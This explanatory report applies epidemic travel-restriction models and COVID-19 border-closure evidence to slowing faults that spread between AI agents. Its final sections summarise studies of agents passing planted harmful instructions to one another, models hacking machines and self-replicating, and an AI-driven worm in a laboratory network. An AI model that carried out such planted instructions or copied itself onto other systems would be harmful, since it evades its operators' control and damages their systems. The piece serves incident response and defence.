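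This is probably because the travellers who get through are the most dangerous ones. They still have most of their infectious period ahead of them, while those with symptoms are already partway through theirs. The delay depends on how many outbreaks the missed travellers can start. Likewise, a filter that removes 90 per cent of harmful messages between agents will delay spread by less than 3.3 doubling times if the messages it misses are the ones agents are most likely to act on.

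### Slower growth makes the same cut worth more

The delay from a given cut in travel is proportional to the doubling time, so halving the growth rate doubles the delay. Epstein, Goedecke and colleagues (2007), in *Controlling Pandemic Flu*, found this effect in a model of 155 large cities. With an R of 1.7, a 95 per cent travel restriction delayed the average arrival of influenza in the United States by 13 days, from day 18 to day 31, for an outbreak beginning in Hong Kong. With an R of 1.4, the delay was 20 to 23 days.

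Slowing the outbreak also delays the first arrival, even without a travel restriction. In the city of 10 million, if infections doubled every 8.4 days from the start, the first infected traveller would arrive on about day 74 instead of day 41. This 33-day delay is longer than the 28 days gained by cutting travel by 99 per cent.

An AI operator might slow a fault's spread by limiting how many messages each agent can send per hour. If this stretched the imagined doubling time from one hour to two, a 90 per cent cut would delay the spread by 6.6 hours, as much as a 99 per cent cut without the limit. Combining the limit with the smaller cut could be easier when the operator cannot find or control the last few connections.

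### A cut after seeding removes only later arrivals

Closing a border does nothing about infected people already inside. Once they are there, the benefit of closing it depends on how much later arrivals would have added to the outbreak, which is less than one would expect from their number.

Suppose infected travellers have been arriving for three weeks, and the outbreak doubles every 4.2 days at both the source and the destination. Three weeks is five doubling times, so the source now sends 32 times as many infected people per day as it did at the beginning. But each of the earliest arrivals has led to 32 cases on average. The two effects cancel out, so each day's arrivals account for about the same number of current cases.

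If the government now closes the border completely, the outbreak three weeks later will come from three weeks of arrivals instead of six. It will be half the size it would have been, which is a delay of one doubling time, or 4.2 days. Blocking 99 per cent of arrivals from the start would have delayed it by 28 days.

*Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures* (Borgs, Huang and Zhao, 2025) proves a stronger result for two large communities with regular travel between them. The infection reaches the second community long before a noticeable share of the first is infected. In the city of 10 million, infections would reach 1 per cent of the population on about day 70, and by then about 60 infected travellers would already have reached the destination. Borgs and colleagues show that a travel ban at this stage has a negligible effect on the final size of the second outbreak. Reducing transmission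 enough inside the second community can still prevent a large outbreak. The proof assumes that many people are away from home at any time, so it does not apply to a remote island with a few visitors a week.

In Epstein and colleagues' model, the 95 per cent cut in travel did not delay influenza's first arrival in the United States when the outbreak started in London in January. The virus arrived after an average of 5.5 days with or without the cut. The cut took effect only when a city reached 1,000 cases, and the virus had probably left London by then.

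A ban soon after the first detected case can still help, because not every infected arrival starts an outbreak. Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, simulated two regions that each had an R of 1.5. Without restrictions, an average of 49 per cent of the second region's population caught the disease. A complete ban at the first locally detected case reduced this by 73 per cent, because some early imported infections died out by chance and no others replaced them. When the ban began only after 11 detected cases, the reduction was less than 20 per cent.

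### Where the formula breaks down

The logarithm comes from steady exponential growth at the source. *Fluctuation effects in metapopulation models* finds that the formula holds only for intermediate amounts of travel. If travel is very heavy, an infected person may leave almost as soon as the outbreak begins, so there is little time for the growth the formula relies on. If travel is very light, the outbreak may peak before anyone infected leaves.

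A nearly complete closure leaves little travel, and the formula underestimates the benefit when travel is light. Ryu and colleagues give the average delays from a model with an R of 1.8 and restrictions beginning 20 days after the first case. The predictions in this table use a doubling time of 2.3 days, which fits the model's result for an 80 per cent cut.

| Share of travel stopped | Formula | Model |
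|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.3 days | 5.3 days |
| 90% | 7.6 days | 11.7 days |
| 99% | 15 days | 131.7 days |

At 99 per cent, the model's delay is almost nine times the prediction. This is probably because, in many of the simulations, the source outbreak had passed its peak before an infected traveller got through. The number of infected people was then falling, so the chance of exporting a case fell each day. A few very long waits can also raise the average.

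This departure begins at deeper cuts when the original traffic was heavier. In another model that Ryu and colleagues reviewed, cutting travel to the United States by 90 per cent delayed the peak of the epidemic by 1.5 weeks, a 99 per cent cut delayed it by 3 weeks, and a 99.9 per cent cut by 6 weeks. The first two delays fit the logarithm exactly, but the third is longer than the 4.5 weeks it predicts. The United States normally receives so many visitors that many still arrive after a 99 per cent cut.

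Small, isolated places can delay an epidemic for much longer, and may escape it altogether. A model of 17 Pacific island countries and territories estimated that six would have a better than even chance of avoiding a pandemic with an R of 1.5 if they cut travel by 99 per cent. In the 1918–19 pandemic, strict border controls on four South Pacific islands, including several days of quarantine for ships, delayed influenza by 3 to 30 months. Caley and colleagues also found a 74 per cent chance that an epidemic with an R of 1.5 would never arrive with 10 travellers a day, quarantine of whole flights, masks and early reporting of symptoms. But with an R of 3.5, the same measures only delayed its arrival from day 17 to day 26.

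The formula also assumes that the source outbreak keeps growing. If each region ends its own outbreak, cutting travel can stop the spread between regions instead of delaying it. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2020) consider how many other regions one infected region infects before it controls its own outbreak. This number is proportional to the travel rate and grows exponentially with the time a region takes to act. If each region would infect three others, a 77 per cent cut in travel lowers the average to about 0.7, and the chain dies out.

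Bajardi and colleagues did a similar calculation but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They found that the region-to-region number stays well above 1 unless R is very low or the travel cut is extremely large, because a few airports have so many connections. The results differ partly because Bajardi and colleagues let each local outbreak run its full course, while Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam assume that regions intervene. Similarly, even an imperfect cut between companies may be enough to end an AI incident if most companies that receive the fault can remove it from their own systems.

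The formula describes one source and one destination, but by the time a country closes its border with the source, its neighbours may have outbreaks of their own. A 99 per cent cut in traffic from the source then delays the outbreak by less than 28 days, because infected people also arrive from the neighbours. An AI operator who blocks one faulty group of agents has the same problem if the fault has already reached a supplier's agents.

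Growth rates can also change during the delay. Influenza spreads more easily in winter, and Epstein and colleagues found that postponing an outbreak can push it into a worse season. For an outbreak starting in Hong Kong in January, the 95 per cent restriction reduced the six-month case count in the model's cities from 194 million to 82 million. But by the end of the pandemic, the total was higher with the restriction (392 million) than without it (358 million).

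If the number of infected people at the source is constant, infected travellers leave at a steady rate and the delay no longer depends on a logarithm. A 90 per cent cut in travel then makes the average wait for the first one ten times as long. This case may matter more for AI systems than for countries, because a fault can reach every agent in a group very quickly. A fault that starts in one agent and doubles every hour would reach all 10,000 agents in a deployment in a little over 13 hours if growth did not slow towards the end. After that, the number of affected agents stays the same until someone repairs them, and cutting their remaining connections to other systems by 90 per cent makes the expected wait before the fault next spreads to another system ten times as long.

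## What the closures of early 2020 achieved

The closure of Wuhan and the flight restrictions that followed cut the number of infected travellers leaving China by roughly 70 to 80 per cent for a few weeks. The time this gained for other countries is much less certain. Researchers have estimated a delay of two days or less for Japan and about a month for Australia.

All these figures compare what happened with a counterfactual. Nobody could observe February 2020 with Wuhan's airport open, so researchers had to construct that version of events. They mainly did so in three ways:

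- They simulated the epidemic, checked the simulation against real cases, and ran it again with normal travel.
- They fitted a curve to the growth in cases before the closure and extended it.
- They used travel from an earlier year. *The effect of human mobility restrictions on the COVID-19 transmission network* matches dates by the Chinese New Year, so that 3 February 2019 stands in for 23 January 2020, because both fell two days before the holiday.

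Each method relies on assumptions that may be wrong. A simulation makes assumptions about how the virus spreads. Extending a curve assumes that nothing except the closure would have slowed the growth. Using the previous year's travel assumes that people would have travelled as usual, even though the epidemic was already frightening many of them into staying at home.

### Spread within China

Chinazzi and colleagues used the first method. Their model divides each population into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or removed (recovered, isolated or dead). The simulations began between 15 November and 1 December 2019 with 40 people who had caught the virus from animals. The team then looked for values of R that reproduced the infections other countries had found in travellers from China, allowing for the possibility that those countries were finding as few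 as 40 per cent of these infections.

The model's estimate for 22 January, the day before the closure, was about 117,600 infections in Wuhan and 7,500 in the rest of mainland China. The second number is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 3,500 to 16,100. The infections outside Wuhan were only about 6 per cent of the total, but they were spread over several cities, and each city could now have its own outbreak even if no more infected people arrived from Wuhan.

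Closing Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only 3 to 5 days. By 31 January, the closure had reduced infections outside the city by about 10 per cent, with a range of 1 to 58 per cent depending on the place. It made no noticeable difference in Wuhan itself. These figures assume that infected people kept infecting others at the same rate, so they isolate the effect of stopping travel.

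The rule that each day's arrivals account for about the same number of later cases gives much the same result. If infected people could leave Wuhan from the start of the simulated epidemic, they had 53 to 69 days to leave before the closure. Blocking travel for eight days should then reduce cases elsewhere by 10 to 13 per cent. After five weeks the reduction should be 34 to 40 per cent, equivalent to a delay of about three days.

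### Exports fell, then recovered

The effect on other countries was larger at first. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that closing Wuhan reduced the number of cases exported from mainland China by 77 per cent in early February, because about 86 per cent of exported cases had come from the city. After the closure, the largest sources were Shanghai, with 28 per cent of the remaining risk, Beijing with 14 per cent and Shenzhen with 13 per cent.

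Exported cases began to rise again within two to three weeks, about what one would expect from the growth rate. If the other cities initially supplied 14 per cent of exported cases and their outbreaks doubled every 4.2 days, they would match the original total in 12 days.

The closure also changed which countries were most exposed. Thailand's share of the risk fell from 23 to 13 per cent, while South Korea's rose from 7 to 11 per cent. A country with many flights from Wuhan benefited more than one whose visitors came mostly from Shanghai or Beijing.

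Chinazzi and colleagues then added the restrictions that airlines and foreign governments imposed in early February. They didn't know exactly how much these had reduced traffic, so they tried cuts of 40 and 90 per cent to and from mainland China, each with three levels of transmission inside China. The table gives the number of imported cases that other countries would be detecting each day by 1 March.

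| Transmission in China | 40% less travel | 90% less travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 170 a day | 35 a day |
| 25% lower | 26 a day | 5 a day |
| 50% lower | Fewer than 10 a day | Fewer than 10 a day |

A 40 per cent cut in travel combined with a 25 per cent cut in transmission produced fewer imported cases than a 90 per cent cut in travel alone. With transmission unchanged, even the 90 per cent cut delayed the epidemic in mainland China by no more than two weeks. Reducing transmission worked better because it slowed the growth in infections that was offsetting the fall in travellers. Cutting transmission by 25 per cent lowers R from 2.57 to about 1.9, and cutting it by 50 per cent lowers R to about 1.3.

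The cases that countries detected after 23 January fit the 50 per cent scenario. China was reducing transmission while other countries were reducing travel, and both contributed to the low numbers. Even in this favourable scenario, the model produced about 100 importations worldwide by 1 February, each involving one or more people who could start an outbreak. Many of these travellers went undetected, which is consistent with the outbreaks that appeared in Italy, Iran and South Korea later that month.

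The model simplifies travel by treating everyone who lives near an airport as equally likely to fly and by leaving out the tendency of families to travel together. It also assumes the restrictions would last until the end of June.

### Counting the cases that never left

Wells, Sah and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of international travel and border control measures on the global spread*, found a similar reduction with a simpler method. They used the number of new cases China reported each day instead of simulating the epidemic there, and estimated how likely an infected person was to travel abroad from the cases other countries had reported. They then compared the number of exported cases with and without the lockdowns of Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei.

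By 15 February, an estimated 230 infected people had left mainland China, 71 per cent fewer than the 779 expected without lockdowns. During the 24 days of lockdown, an average of five left each day, 81 per cent fewer than without it. The reduction in the total is smaller because it includes people who left before the lockdowns began on 23 January. The first infected person most likely left around 31 December, more than three weeks before the lockdowns.

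Wells and colleagues estimated that screening at foreign airports caught 82 infected travellers over the same period, while the lockdowns kept 549 from leaving. Screening performed poorly mainly because 64 per cent of the infected travellers had no symptoms yet when they landed.

Wells and colleagues found that, despite the 81 per cent reduction, the lockdowns delayed the point at which total exports passed 50 by only three days. Counting from 23 January onwards, the total passed 50 on about 28 January with the lockdowns and 25 January without them.

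That delay depends heavily on the choice of 50 cases, which the outbreak would reach very soon after the lockdowns began. With the lockdowns, about five infected people left each day, or about 120 in the 24 days to 15 February. Without them, about 27 a day would have left on average, so the total would have passed 120 before the end of January. Measured at 120 cases, the delay was more than two weeks.

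### A short delay in Japan and a long one in Australia

Two teams tried to estimate how long the restrictions postponed an outbreak in another country.

In *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics of Novel Coronavirus*, Anzai, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) fitted an exponential curve to the exported cases that countries outside China had reported up to 27 January, allowing five days after the closure for new infections to show. The curve predicted another 321 cases between 28 January and 6 February, but countries reported 95. The researchers attributed the difference of 226 cases (95 per cent confidence interval 86 to 449), or 70 per cent of the predicted cases, to reduced travel. The calculation uses no data on travel, so it counts anything else that slowed the growth in reported cases as an effect of the restrictions.

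They estimated that six infected people in Japan had escaped contact tracing, three of them known cases of local infection and three added to allow for people without symptoms. Even with an R of 2.2, the chain of infections from a single case has about a 59 per cent chance of dying out in this model, but the chance that all six chains die out is only about 4 per cent.

Reducing importations made a large outbreak only slightly less likely. With a reproduction number (R) of 2.2, the probability fell by 7 percentage points if officials traced and isolated 10 per cent of contacts, and by 20 points if they traced and isolated 50 per cent. The median delay to an outbreak was less than a day with an R of 2.2 or 3.7, and one to two days with an R of 1.5.

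*Delaying the COVID-19 epidemic in Australia* (Adekunle, Meehan and colleagues, 2020) is much more favourable, estimating that Australia's ban on travel from China delayed widespread local transmission by about a month. The researchers simulated spread between countries 1,000 times, using flight data from March 2018 to represent normal travel. Without the ban, they estimated, Australia would have received more than 70 imported cases by 2 March. It actually recorded 15, a reduction of 79 per cent.

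The team also tested reducing Australia's own R from 2.63 to 1.73, the level they assumed China had reached after January. This added another five weeks. Bans on travellers from Iran, South Korea and Italy made little difference, partly because the model had far fewer infections in those countries than in China.

### Why 80 per cent fewer cases can mean only a few days

Under the delay formula, stopping 80 per cent of infected travellers gains only about 10 days when an outbreak doubles every 4.2 days. The following table applies the formula to the three estimates, using a doubling time of 4.2 days for Wells and colleagues and for Adekunle and colleagues, and 4.95 days for Anzai and colleagues, who calculated that figure for their own study.

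| Study | Fall in cases exported or imported | Formula | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues | 81% | 10 days | 3 days, to 50 exported cases |
| Anzai and colleagues | 70% | 9 days | 2 days or less, to a major epidemic in Japan |
| Adekunle and colleagues | 79% | 9 days | About a month, to widespread spread in Australia |

The formula explains why none of these restrictions produced a delay of several months. It does not explain why the delays differ so much, since it predicts almost the same delay for all three. The formula estimates the time until the first infected traveller arrives from an outbreak that keeps growing, but these studies measured later events in countries that infected travellers had already reached.

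The estimate for Japan is short partly because of how Anzai and colleagues calculated it. They reduced the daily risk of an epidemic by the fall in the probability that a major epidemic would happen at all, which was much smaller than the 70 per cent fall in cases. Putting 70 per cent into the same equation gives a delay of about five days. The equation also starts when the risk is already high, with an even chance of a major epidemic within four days if travel continues. A restriction that begins so late gains less time than the formula predicts.

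The formula probably underestimates the delay for Australia. Adekunle and colleagues assumed that R in China fell to 1.73 at the end of January. If the average generation interval was 7.5 days, infections would then have doubled about every eight days, and a 79 per cent reduction would have caused a delay of about 18 days.

The ban may also have stopped far more than 79 per cent of the travellers it applied to. Anzai and colleagues counted 14 cases in Australia that originated in China by 6 February, less than a week after the ban began. Adekunle and colleagues counted 15 by 2 March, which suggests that hardly any arrived after 6 February. The two counts come from different datasets, so the comparison is rough. But if one infected traveller got through when more than 50 would otherwise have come, the ban stopped about 98 per cent of them. The formula then gives a delay of more than three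 weeks, even with a doubling time of 4.2 days.

Reports on AI incidents can be misleading in the same way. If an operator says it blocked 80 per cent of the harmful messages sent during an incident, the total may include messages sent before the block began. A reader needs to know what share got through afterwards, and whether the fault was still growing at the source. If it was, blocking 80 per cent delayed the harm by about 2.3 doubling times.

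### What the systematic reviews concluded

Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in reviews of health research, published its first systematic review on this subject in September 2020. A systematic review collects every study that meets criteria set in advance and assesses how reliable the results are. *Travel‐related control measures to contain the COVID‐19 pandemic* (2020) covered 25 studies of COVID-19 and some of earlier coronaviruses. According to the review, restrictions on cross-border travel reduced cases by 26 to 90 per cent and delayed outbreaks by 2 to 26 days.

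Accounts of that review differ on what the first range measures. CEIDEM's *Travel‐related control measures to contain the COVID‐19 pandemic*, a summary from a centre at Manipal in India, describes it as a reduction in new cases. Grépin, Aston and Burns (2023), in *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe it as a reduction in imported cases. The difference matters because a large fall in imported cases may prevent few local infections, as the Japanese estimate shows. Grépin, Aston and Burns also say the range is probably too high, because many of the studies gave border restrictions credit for cases that the closure of Wuhan had already prevented.

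The updated review, Burns, Movsisyan and colleagues (2021), in *International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic*, included 62 studies, all on COVID-19. More studies made the ranges wider:

| Outcome | Range of benefits reported |
|---|---|
| Imported or exported cases | 18% to 99% fewer |
| Cases in the community | 1.8% to 97.8% fewer |
| Time to an outbreak | Delayed by less than 1 day to 85 days |

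Some studies also found no effect for at least some results. Burns and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on all three outcomes as very low, the lowest of four levels. They warned that the true effects are "likely to be substantially different" from those reported. All 31 studies of travel restrictions were modelling studies. Many relied on questionable assumptions or lacked a proper uncertainty analysis, and some reported no check against outside data.

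These ranges combine different countries, restrictions and stages of the epidemic, so a government can't take the middle of the range as a forecast for its own border. Very low certainty means that the studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect, not that the effect was small.

*Evidence of the effectiveness of travel-related measures during the early phase* (Grépin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) was somewhat more positive. The review included restrictions within China, which Cochrane had left out, and found that studies consistently estimated that closing Wuhan reduced exported cases by 70 to 80 per cent. But 26 of the 29 studies were models, and the reviewers judged the overall quality to be low. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share the same early case counts and similar assumptions.

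Later research did not settle how much the closures achieved. Grépin, Aston and Burns brought together five reviews covering 135 different studies. They concluded that restrictions on travellers from Wuhan were probably effective for a time but could not stop the virus from spreading worldwide. They found little evidence that most other travel restrictions, including full border closures, were particularly effective, partly because none of the studies that used real-world observations looked at border closure on its own.

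### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Among the studies that Grépin, Ho and colleagues reviewed, Tian and colleagues found that closing Wuhan delayed the virus's arrival in other Chinese cities by 2.9 days, yet reduced the national total of cases by 73 per cent by 19 February. Tang and colleagues estimated a 91 per cent reduction in infections in Beijing over seven days. Chinazzi and colleagues' figure of 10 per cent does not contradict either estimate, because it covers a different area, all of mainland China outside Wuhan, and an earlier date, 31 January.

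The effect of foreign travel restrictions is also hard to isolate because governments did many things at once. Wuhan was closed about a week before most foreign restrictions on China began, so a study that ignores the closure will credit those restrictions with preventing cases that could no longer have left the city. In one example from the same review, Adiga and colleagues estimated that flight suspensions delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by four to five days on average, and by more than ten in Ethiopia and Qatar, but did not separate this from the effect of the closure. Another model, cited by Grépin, Aston and Burns, separated the two and found that foreign restrictions prevented only a few hundred more exported cases by the end of February, partly because the closure had already stopped so many.

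As well as restricting travel to and from Wuhan, the closure reduced movement inside the city by 56 per cent, according to *Human mobility restrictions and the spread of the Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020). This would have lowered transmission there. Hong Kong closed border crossings, quarantined arrivals, shut schools and introduced social distancing between January and March. A study of these measures found that together they reduced R, but could not determine how much the border controls contributed.

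An AI operator has the same problem if it blocks messages, changes the model and warns its customers within the same hour. Unlike a government, it may be able to introduce a measure for some groups of agents a few minutes before others and compare the results. This leaves the later groups exposed for longer, so it makes sense only when the measure is burdensome to keep in place or the operator is unsure whether it works.

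Many people also stopped travelling without being told to. *Human mobility restrictions and the spread of the Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* tries to separate the effect of the closure from those of panic, reactions to the virus and the New Year holiday, and attributes a 56 per cent reduction in travel out of Wuhan to the closure. *Does city lockdown prevent the spread of COVID-19?* uses synthetic control, which compares Wuhan with a weighted combination of other Chinese cities, and finds a reduction of about 50 per cent.

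Separating the effect of a ban from the fall in travel that would have happened anyway can change the estimated delay considerably. Suppose travel from an infected city falls by 90 per cent after a ban, but would have fallen by half without one. If cases double every 4.2 days, the whole reduction delays spread by 14 days. Voluntary decisions account for about 4 of those days and the ban for the other 10. Few studies make this adjustment, or allow for travellers who go to another country when the first one refuses them.

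The case counts are unreliable. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that mainland China was detecting about one infection in four. Restrictions can also change the share of infections a country detects. If a government begins screening passengers when it reduces flights, it may report more imported cases even though fewer infected people are arriving.

Genetic evidence avoids some of these problems, because researchers can use differences between virus samples to estimate how many separate introductions started local chains of infection. Grépin, Aston and Burns cite a study estimating that Switzerland's strictest border measures reduced the number of virus lineages arriving from abroad by 86 to 98 per cent. This is direct evidence of fewer introductions, but it does not show how much the measures delayed or reduced the Swiss epidemic.

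Comparisons between countries tend to suggest longer delays than most of the models do. Yang and colleagues found, using data from 165 countries, that early travel controls delayed the first peak in cases by an average of five weeks. But a peak comes well after the first outbreak, and its date depends on what a country does at home as well as at its border. Governments that restricted travel early may also have been quicker to test people, trace contacts and close schools, so those measures may account for some of the five weeks.

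## Measuring how fast a fault passes between AI agents

The delay formula needs a doubling time. Epidemiologists estimated one for COVID-19 from reported cases and travel data, but most figures for faults passing between AI agents come from experiments published in 2026. These experiments give responders a rough idea of how fast a fault might spread and show what to count during a real incident.

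### What to measure

Four quantities determine how fast a fault spreads:

- the number of other agents that an affected agent reaches in a given time, through messages, shared files or anything else they read
- the chance that one of these contacts passes the fault on
- the generation interval
- the rate of clean-up, meaning the share of affected agents that people or software repair in a given time

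Three of them give R:

R = contacts per hour × chance of passing the fault on × hours before clean-up

Suppose an affected agent contacts six others an hour, passes the fault on in 10 per cent of those contacts and stays affected for five hours. Its R is 3. If engineers repaired each agent after an hour and a half, R would be 0.9 and the fault would die out.

R and the generation interval then give the doubling time:

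doubling time = generation interval × ln 2 / ln R

This is exact only if every interval has the same length. Variation makes the true doubling time shorter, as it did for COVID-19.

A responder in a hurry can skip these steps and count the affected agents at two different times. If there are 12 at two o'clock and 48 at three, the number has doubled twice in an hour, so the doubling time is 30 minutes and a 90 per cent cut gives a delay of about 100 minutes. This works even if the responder finds only a quarter of the affected agents, as long as that share stays the same. If monitoring improves between the two counts, growth will look faster than it is.

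However, the responder can't tell from two counts how to slow the fault down. That requires the separate quantities, such as contacts and time to repair, because halving each one calls for different actions.

### The chance that a contact passes the fault on

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how often one AI agent could pass harmful instructions to another in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents that had more than 40,000 active copies. In each of 2,250 trials, an affected agent tried to pass the instructions to a second agent. A trial succeeded if the second agent stored the instructions, carried them out after a restart and sent them on in a later conversation. The success rate was 63 per cent overall, and ranged from 40 per cent for agents running the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for those running Minimax-M2.5.

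The chance of a fault passing at each contact depends on what counts as a contact. The affected agent could try up to three times in each trial, and its first attempt succeeded only 22 to 62 per cent of the time. A responder who counts every conversation as a contact should therefore use a lower chance than one who counts pairs of agents.

The success rate also leaves out some of the spread. With Kimi-K2.5, 55 per cent of the agents sent the instructions on, but only 40 per cent met all three conditions. Some agents spread the fault without acting on it, much as people without symptoms spread COVID-19. A responder who looks only for agents that act on the fault will miss the ones that only pass it on.

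The chance that a fault passes to the next agent can fall as the fault travels. In chains of up to five handovers, it was 86 to 96 per cent per handover when the text travelled in an unchanged file or web page. When each agent had to write the text out again, the wording drifted and the chance fell to 74 per cent.

A measurement can also go out of date quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts and the later Opus 4.6 in 81 per cent. That increase took 12 months, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. If every copy made five attempts, R would have risen from 0.3 to about 4.

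### Contacts and clean-up

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an affected agent meets five others per cycle, but did not measure this. A cycle is one round of interaction, with no stated length. Multiplying five by the measured success rates gives an R between 2.0 and 4.2.

That R is for a single cycle. If people clean 5 per cent of affected agents per cycle, an agent stays affected for 20 cycles on average. It could pass the fault to 40 or more others in that time if it kept meeting unaffected ones.

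Zhang and colleagues then simulated 40,000 agents, each with five contacts per cycle. Agents could catch the fault again after someone had cleaned them. The clean-up rates were assumptions too. A rate of 5 per cent per cycle represents occasional manual checks, and 50 per cent represents a very active response. The experiments do suggest that agents won't recover without clean-up, because the harmful instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials.

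The table shows the share of agents still affected once the simulated outbreak levels off. The doubling times and delays come from the simulation's growth rates.

| Clean-up per cycle | Model | Still affected | Doubling time | Delay from a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Kimi-K2.5 | 95% | 0.66 cycles | 2.2 cycles |
| 5% | Minimax-M2.5 | 97% | 0.43 cycles | 1.4 cycles |
| 50% | Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 1.7 cycles | 5.7 cycles |
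| 50% | Minimax-M2.5 | 58% | 0.73 cycles | 2.4 cycles |

If agents interact every ten minutes, with 5 per cent clean-up, cutting 90 per cent of the traffic to another group of agents would protect that group for only 14 to 22 minutes. If they interact once a day, the same cut would protect it for between one and a half and just over two days.

When agents have five contacts per cycle, the outbreak continues even if half of the affected agents are cleaned each cycle. At that clean-up rate, the fault persists only if each affected agent passes it to more than one other per cycle, which takes about 1.6 contacts at the overall success rate of 63 per cent. In the simulation, the fault died out when agents had one contact per cycle and persisted when they had two.

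The number of contacts therefore determines whether the fault survives, but it has the least evidence behind it. An operator who could reduce contacts within the affected group from five to 0.5 would end the outbreak for every model in the study if people also cleaned half of the affected agents per cycle. If people cleaned only 5 per cent per cycle, the fault would persist even with 0.5 contacts.

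### The generation interval

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traces a fault from agent to agent, so it does not have to assume a number of contacts. The study simulates groups of 30 people, each with an AI assistant that has a private memory and cannot message the other assistants. The fault travels only in files that people share and ask their assistants to read or write. The researchers ran four models in each of three groups, making 12 runs of up to 60 time steps, and planted three harmful files at the start of each run. They worked out which assistants had passed on the fault by checking which files each assistant had read before picking it up.

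Assistants that picked up the fault in the first 15 steps passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. The median generation interval was 10 steps, and half of the intervals were between 7 and 16 steps. The table applies the doubling-time formula to these figures, using a generation interval of 10 steps for every model.

| Model | Early R | Doubling time | Delay from a 90% cut |
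|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 25 steps | 83 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 15 steps | 51 steps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 15 steps | 50 steps |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 9 steps | 31 steps |
| All models | 1.66 | 14 steps | 45 steps |

Allowing for the variation in intervals changes these doubling times by less than a tenth, if the intervals follow a gamma distribution (a common assumption in epidemiology). The small number of assistants matters more. Each early R is based on 19 to 30 assistants, and the R for Kimi-K2.6 would fall to about 1.4 without a single assistant that affected 19 others.

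A step has no fixed length in real time, but each of the 30 assistants had a task roughly every nine or ten steps (about 190 tasks in 60 steps), which is close to the generation interval. According to the study, the interval is mainly a result of this schedule. If people asked their assistants to read or write a shared file about once an hour, the generation interval would be about an hour, the doubling time 1.4 hours and the delay from a 90 per cent cut 4.5 hours. At once a day, the delay would be 4.5 days.

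### When growth follows a straight line

In the runs, the number of affected assistants grew by about one every two steps, or one every two to three steps for GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than doubling at regular intervals. Among assistants that picked up the fault between steps 16 and 30, R was below 1 for every model, because fewer unaffected assistants were left.

Growth was also slow because unaffected assistants did not read harmful files very often. In the study's smaller networks, an unaffected assistant that read a harmful file picked up the fault 69 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But only 18 to 55 per cent of the files that unaffected assistants read were harmful.

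Cutting traffic has a different effect when the number of affected agents grows linearly. The expected number of times the fault has left the group then grows with the square of the elapsed time, so cutting 90 per cent of outgoing traffic makes the average wait for the first escape √10 times as long, or about 3.2 times. An average wait of 10 steps becomes about 32.

The effect of the same cut depends on how the number of affected agents is changing, which a responder can see by plotting the count over time. If the count rises by the same percentage each hour, the ordinary delay formula applies and the cut adds a fixed delay. If it rises by the same number each hour, the cut multiplies the wait by 3.2. If it has stopped changing, the cut multiplies the wait by ten.

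### Most affected agents pass the fault to no one

Across the 12 runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53 per cent of the 318 affected assistants did not pass the fault on. The fifth that spread it most caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. Running out of time explains only part of why so many assistants did not spread the fault. Among those that picked it up by step 30, at least 20 steps before the runs ended, 43 per cent still did not pass it on.

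The three assistants that spread the fault furthest directly affected 19, 16 and 12 others. Each had its files read by more assistants than any other in its run. By contrast, no assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna affected more than three others.

R is hard to estimate from a few cases because spread is uneven. With an R of 1.66 and the variation the study found, the average over ten affected agents could easily fall between 0.3 and 3, so a responder would not know whether the fault was growing. With a hundred agents, the likely range narrows to 1.2–2.1. The responder should also leave out agents that picked up the fault very recently, since they have had little time to pass it on.

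It also means that many introductions die out. If the fault reaches one agent in a new group, then on the same figures it has about a 64 per cent chance of dying out there, compared with 33 per cent if all agents were equally likely to pass it on. A fault that dies out in one customer's system may therefore still spread widely in the next.

A quiet period can be misleading too, because harmful files stay in circulation. In one run, a chain of transmission stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants. In another, a file written at step 5 was still affecting new readers 41 steps later. That file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 affected assistants, either directly or through other assistants it had reached.

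### An AI-driven worm in a laboratory network

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one that uses a freely downloadable AI model to work out how to break into each machine it finds. They ran it 15 times for seven days each in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines.

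On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. About 44 per cent of its attempts to take control succeeded, and 88 per cent of the machines it controlled ran a copy, so each attempt had about a 39 per cent chance of passing the worm on. Copies on other machines could retry a target that had resisted, so the worm's overall reach was much higher than this rate suggests. The longest chain of copies in a run averaged 5.1 generations, or about one generation every 33 hours.

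The worm took about five days to reach half the network, largely because each target required hundreds of requests to the AI model. That is about four doublings, or one every 30 hours, so a 90 per cent cut would delay the worm by roughly four days. This is only a rough average, because growth was linear at first here too, and the first doublings were much faster than the later ones.

Laboratory conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one known weakness, none had active defences, and each could reach all the others. The model also ran on a shared pool of processors, so an attacker starting from one suitable machine might not match the measured speeds. In a separate test, the worm set up its own copy of the model and started a new copy of itself in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

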